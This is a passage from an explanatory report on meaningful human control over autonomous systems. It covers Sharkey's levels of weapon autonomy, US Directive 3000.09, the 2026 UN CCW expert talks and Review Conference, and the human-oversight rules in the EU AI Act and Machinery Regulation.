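Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield and prominent campaigner against autonomous weapons, adapted Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation to weapons in a 2016 book chapter, *Staying in the Loop*. He reduced the levels to five and judged each one.

| Level | What the program does | What the person does | Sharkey's view |
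|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing until the person has chosen | Selects the target and starts the attack | Acceptable if she deliberates first |
| 2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses which to attack, if any | Can be acceptable on the same condition |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve before the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Selects a target | Has a limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Selects a target and attacks | Nothing | Unacceptable |

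Sharkey rejects level 3, even though nothing happens until somebody says yes, because of how people reason. Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic reasoning from slow, deliberate reasoning. Fast reasoning works well for routine tasks, but it leads people to suppress doubt, favour what they already believe and ignore missing evidence. An operator who has to approve a target needs to deliberate, looking for reasons not to attack it, such as a family sheltering behind the truck. If the program has already picked the truck, she will tend to accept its choice, which is called automation bias. The deadline at level 4 makes this worse, because she may have time only for fast reasoning.

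The conditions Sharkey attaches to his levels of control matter more than the level numbers. Even at level 1, he wants the operator to understand the situation around the target, to have time to consider whether the attack is necessary, and to be able to call it off quickly. An operator who chooses the target herself but has only five seconds to do it would not meet these conditions. An operator at level 3, where the program chooses the target, might come closer to meeting them if she had twenty minutes and her own camera to check the choice.

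Defensive weapons are a difficult case for him. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and navies have long used guns that can find and fire at missiles automatically. Requiring the crew to deliberate would probably get them killed without protecting anyone, since the missile has nobody in it. That is a good reason for an exception, but it depends on the type of target and on whether civilian aircraft are nearby, and the scale includes neither factor.

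### Limits on the weapon and where it is used

Sharkey's levels describe the moment of attack, but people can also limit a weapon beforehand. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), written for UNIDIR, sets out three ways to exercise control. People can control the weapon's parameters, such as the types of target it may attack. They can control the environment, for example by using the weapon only in a certain area. They can also control the weapon during use through human–machine interaction, by supervising it and stepping in. Puscas credits this classification to a 2020 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

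A fire service could apply all three to its rescue robot by preventing it from pulling anything heavier than 20 kilograms, restricting it to the second floor for ten minutes, and having the firefighter watch it with a stop button at hand.

Of these, only the last needs anyone to be present while the machine is working. The others can still be stronger than a rushed approval, because a weapon with ten minutes of fuel can't attack anything after that, even if its operator isn't paying attention. But like any instructions given beforehand, they depend on someone predicting what the machine will encounter. Puscas explains that an interface lets operators respond when events don't go as planned or the other limits fail.

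Human control requires a usable interface and an operator with enough training to use it. Puscas argues that artificial intelligence makes both harder to achieve. Operators may trust a system too much or too little, and a system that keeps learning in use may stop behaving as it did during their training. Designers can add a dashboard that shows how the program reached its conclusion, but this gives operators more to interpret and can weaken their control.

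### Human judgement in American policy

The main American rule, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023.

A commander can exercise judgement entirely before an attack, by studying the area and choosing a suitable weapon, even if nobody can call the weapon back after launch. "Control" suggests that somebody can still affect what happens, although campaigners and governments have also used the word for decisions made in advance. American diplomats have argued in the UN talks that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon and situation, and that judgement doesn't require manual control. They have also pointed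 out that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve each strike may control the weapon without exercising much judgement. Sharkey would agree about that operator but draw a very different conclusion about which weapons to allow.

The word "appropriate" sets no minimum, so a government could call almost any arrangement appropriate and nobody outside could show that it was wrong. The rest of the directive is more specific. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further input. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

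Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts several kinds, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, and it allows the review to be waived for urgent military need. It requires that people be able to exercise judgement, but not that anyone be watching when the weapon fires. Because the directive is departmental policy, the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it without asking other countries or passing a law.

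### What the UN experts agreed in September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting "elements of an instrument". Its mandate left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or something weaker. The group worked by consensus, so any member could block the text.

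The experts first had to agree on which weapons they were discussing. The definition in the December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained on the last day of the talks that the definition depends on what a system can do. A drone with an autonomous mode therefore seems to count even if its makers intended crews to fly it by hand most of the time. He also distinguished a weapon sent against a particular formation that people have identified from one that searches for any target of a given class. The second kind selects which objects to attack, so the definition covers it.

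The experts avoided choosing between human judgement and control by requiring both. The draft of July 2026 called for "human judgement and control" and listed four measures to implement them. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments to keep that detail. By September, the wording had become "control and human judgment", which leaves "control" without "human" in front of it. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the experts to attach "human" to both words. According to the United Nations transcript, Greece said it preferred the earlier version but could accept the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

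The experts adopted their report on 4 September. A week later, their chair summarised it for governments preparing the convention's next review conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of that meeting, he said the text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. He said it also specifies how people exercise both, and sets out measures on risk reduction and responsibility.

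That summary does not require an operator to be present during an attack. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked governments in 2025 whether people always need to exercise control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether they can sometimes do so beforehand. Italy said of the final text that people exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly", which suggests that the experts allowed both. Türkiye put on record that it does not read the text as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase. In its view, a weapon may also perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised.

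The philosophers' tracking condition also allows for control in advance, but only if the weapon keeps responding to the relevant reasons. The experts' text had become weaker on this point.

### Why operators need the properties that the experts removed

The July draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. On 3 September the chair told delegates that some governments did not accept these as agreed legal terms or interpret them the same way, while many others considered the paragraph very important. He tried to save it by adding an explanation of each concept, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), but Human Rights Watch reports that the final version mentions none of the four. The text also lost its references to ethical considerations and to design and development, and its scope narrowed from international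 law to the laws of war. Human Rights Watch says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

It is true that the four words have no settled legal meaning, but engineers can say roughly what an operator needs from each.

| Property | What it lets people do |
|---|---|
| Predictability | Anticipate what the weapon will do in the conditions where they send it |
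| Reliability | Judge how often it will fail, and so how much to check or restrict it |
| Explainability | Find out why it picked a target, and whether the reason was a good one |
| Traceability | Connect an attack afterwards with the data, settings and people behind it |

Suppose a commander sends a weapon into a valley to attack tanks. In tests, it recognised 95% of tanks and mistook 1% of tractors for tanks. If the valley holds 20 tanks and 10 tractors, she can expect it to attack 19 tanks and probably no tractors (0.1 on average). At harvest time, with 200 tractors in the fields, she can expect it to attack two of them. If dust makes it mistake 10% of tractors for tanks, she can expect it to attack 20 tractors.

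She can prevent this by keeping the weapon out of the valley until the harvest is over, but only if she knows the error rate and how dust affects it. Limits on the weapon and on the place therefore depend on predictability and reliability. Human supervision of the attack does too, because a person needs some idea of the weapon's normal behaviour to recognise a fault. The *Statement on Box V* (2026) from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, similarly calls users' functional understanding of a weapon a key component of meaningful human control.

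Explanations are probably less useful during an attack. In the simulated pandemic described earlier, health professionals under time pressure hardly read the computer's explanations. Explanations would help more in training, when an operator can learn what the weapon mistakes for a tank, and in an investigation.

The experts kept a related requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. The chair said the measures for reducing risk rest on this ability. A lawyer could argue that part of the deleted requirement survives, because nobody can understand the effects of an unpredictable weapon. However, when the chair revised the draft on 3 September, he said it was difficult to ensure that anyone understands the weapon, so the text would ensure only that understanding is possible. A manual might therefore satisfy the wording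 even if the operator had not read it.

Some governments that objected to the words may well accept them at home. The Pentagon's ethical principles for artificial intelligence, which the 2023 directive applies to weapons, include "traceable" and "reliable". A government can want its weapons to have these properties and still refuse to let other countries define them. Earlier in the talks, the chair dropped a whole paragraph because some delegations thought "shall" sounded too much like a treaty, while others feared "should" would weaken existing obligations.

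### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which closed early on 21 November 2026. Governments agreed to give the experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument by consensus. The experts will also recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so participants settled on "develop".

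Supporters of a treaty had a clear majority. In September, 76 states backed starting negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 states supported binding rules at the conference. According to the ICRC, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee in October calling for negotiations on an instrument. These figures measure different commitments, and none was enough under a consensus rule.

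Austria gave the supporters' main reasons in September. It wanted legal clarity and feared that separate national approaches and interpretations would undermine international law. It also argued that after more than ten years of discussion, another mandate to deliberate would not settle the remaining disputes. Switzerland was more flexible and said it would consider combining binding and political commitments.

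Russia holds that existing law applies fully to these weapons and sees no convincing argument for additional bans or restrictions. It says the weapons can reduce harm to civilians. It accepts that human control is important for complying with the law, but wants each state to decide what form the control takes. A state could then count a two-second veto as control, which would make the requirement almost impossible to enforce from outside, an outcome Austria wants to prevent.

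The United States was more positive about the September text than Russia. It praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement, but said that the experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when a modified weapon should undergo a new legal review. It suggested specialised subgroups and voluntary exchanges between states about their practice. Before the conference, the United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, a report from National Public Radio. France named some of the same unresolved questions but was willing to work on them in treaty negotiations, so the questions don't by themselves explain why the result should be non-binding.

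The ICRC considered even the July draft incomplete. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A soldier may stop being a lawful target the moment he drops his rifle, and a machine may not recognise that he is surrendering.

For other targets, the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank is normally a military object at all times, but the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. Someone has to know what the bus is doing at the moment of the strike. The ICRC's rule would therefore reduce the judgement needed during the attack instead of relying on a person to supply it.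 After the conference, the ICRC said governments had missed an opportunity.

It is unclear how far practice has moved ahead of the talks. According to the National Public Radio report, people still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine and Gaza, while Human Rights Watch refers to a growing number of reports of autonomous weapons on the battlefield. Public information often doesn't show how much a person was involved in a particular strike.

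### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The word "meaningful" has largely dropped out of the official drafts. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a discussion held alongside the September talks with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. The discussion's organisers looked to civilian law, including the European Union's AI Act, for ways to put human judgement and control into practice. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, but its Article 14 describes what a supervisor needs in much more detail than anything the experts agreed in Geneva.

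Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including programs that set the order in which fire crews should answer emergency calls. The supplier must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The table summarises what the overseer must be able to do, with examples for a fire dispatcher.

| What the law requires | Example for the dispatcher |
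|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | She knows that it ranks calls badly when the caller whispers |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she is likely to accept a ranking that looks plausible |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a high rank means urgent, not certain |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can send a crew to the call at the bottom of the list |
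| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can go back to taking calls in the order they arrive |

These requirements focus more on what the person overseeing the system is able to do than on whether someone is present. They apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a supplier can match them to the risk. Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

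Article 14 is unusual among laws in naming automation bias, which gives regulators a reason to ask what a supplier has done about it. But it only requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency, and people who know about automation bias can still show it, particularly when they are busy. A dispatcher who handles 200 calls an hour has 18 seconds for each. Article 14 doesn't say how much time she needs, although a regulator could reasonably decide that nobody can oversee the system effectively at that speed.

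The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people have to verify it separately, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate verification is important because a second person who sees that the first has confirmed the match may simply agree, which would add little control.

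According to the *National Law Review*, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as emergency dispatch, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. Until then, Article 14 describes what the EU expects of designers but doesn't yet bind them.

### Supervising autonomous mobile machinery

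The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers machines closer to the robots that HRI researchers study. These are mobile machines that can travel and work without constant human interaction, such as driverless tractors and warehouse vehicles. A supervisor is responsible for watching the machine remotely, but the role is "non-permanent", which means she doesn't have to watch all the time.

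Where supervision is relevant, the manufacturer has to build in a supervisory function, and the machine must not be able to operate when that function is off. The function has to give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and where it is moving, and alert her to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or imminent, that require her to intervene. The test car in Tempe would have failed this requirement because its alert came too late to be useful.

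The regulation allows the supervisor only to start or stop the machine remotely, or to move it to a safe position. She may do so only when the protective devices are working and she can see the working area, directly or through a camera. This prevents her from driving a tractor into somebody she can't see. These limits suit a tractor in a field, where stopping is nearly always safe, better than they would suit a robot on a burning staircase, where stopping could be dangerous.

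The manufacturer can't leave safety to the supervisor. The machine has to work in an enclosed area or detect people and obstacles around it. The automatic protection doesn't wait for a person to respond, as Bainbridge recommended for fast failures. Other provisions call for designers to fit the interface to its users and, where relevant, to have the machine communicate what it is going to do and why. This is close to what Johnson and colleagues call predictability. The idea is still in machinery law, although the weapons experts removed the word "predictability" from their text.

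Of these rules, the Machinery Regulation is the most specific about the information a supervisor needs, but it emphasizes a working connection to the supervisor more than her attention. She may leave the supervisory function switched on while she is away, and the machine will keep running. The regulation also sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise, so a manufacturer could meet every requirement and sell twenty robots to a fire service that puts one firefighter in charge of them all.
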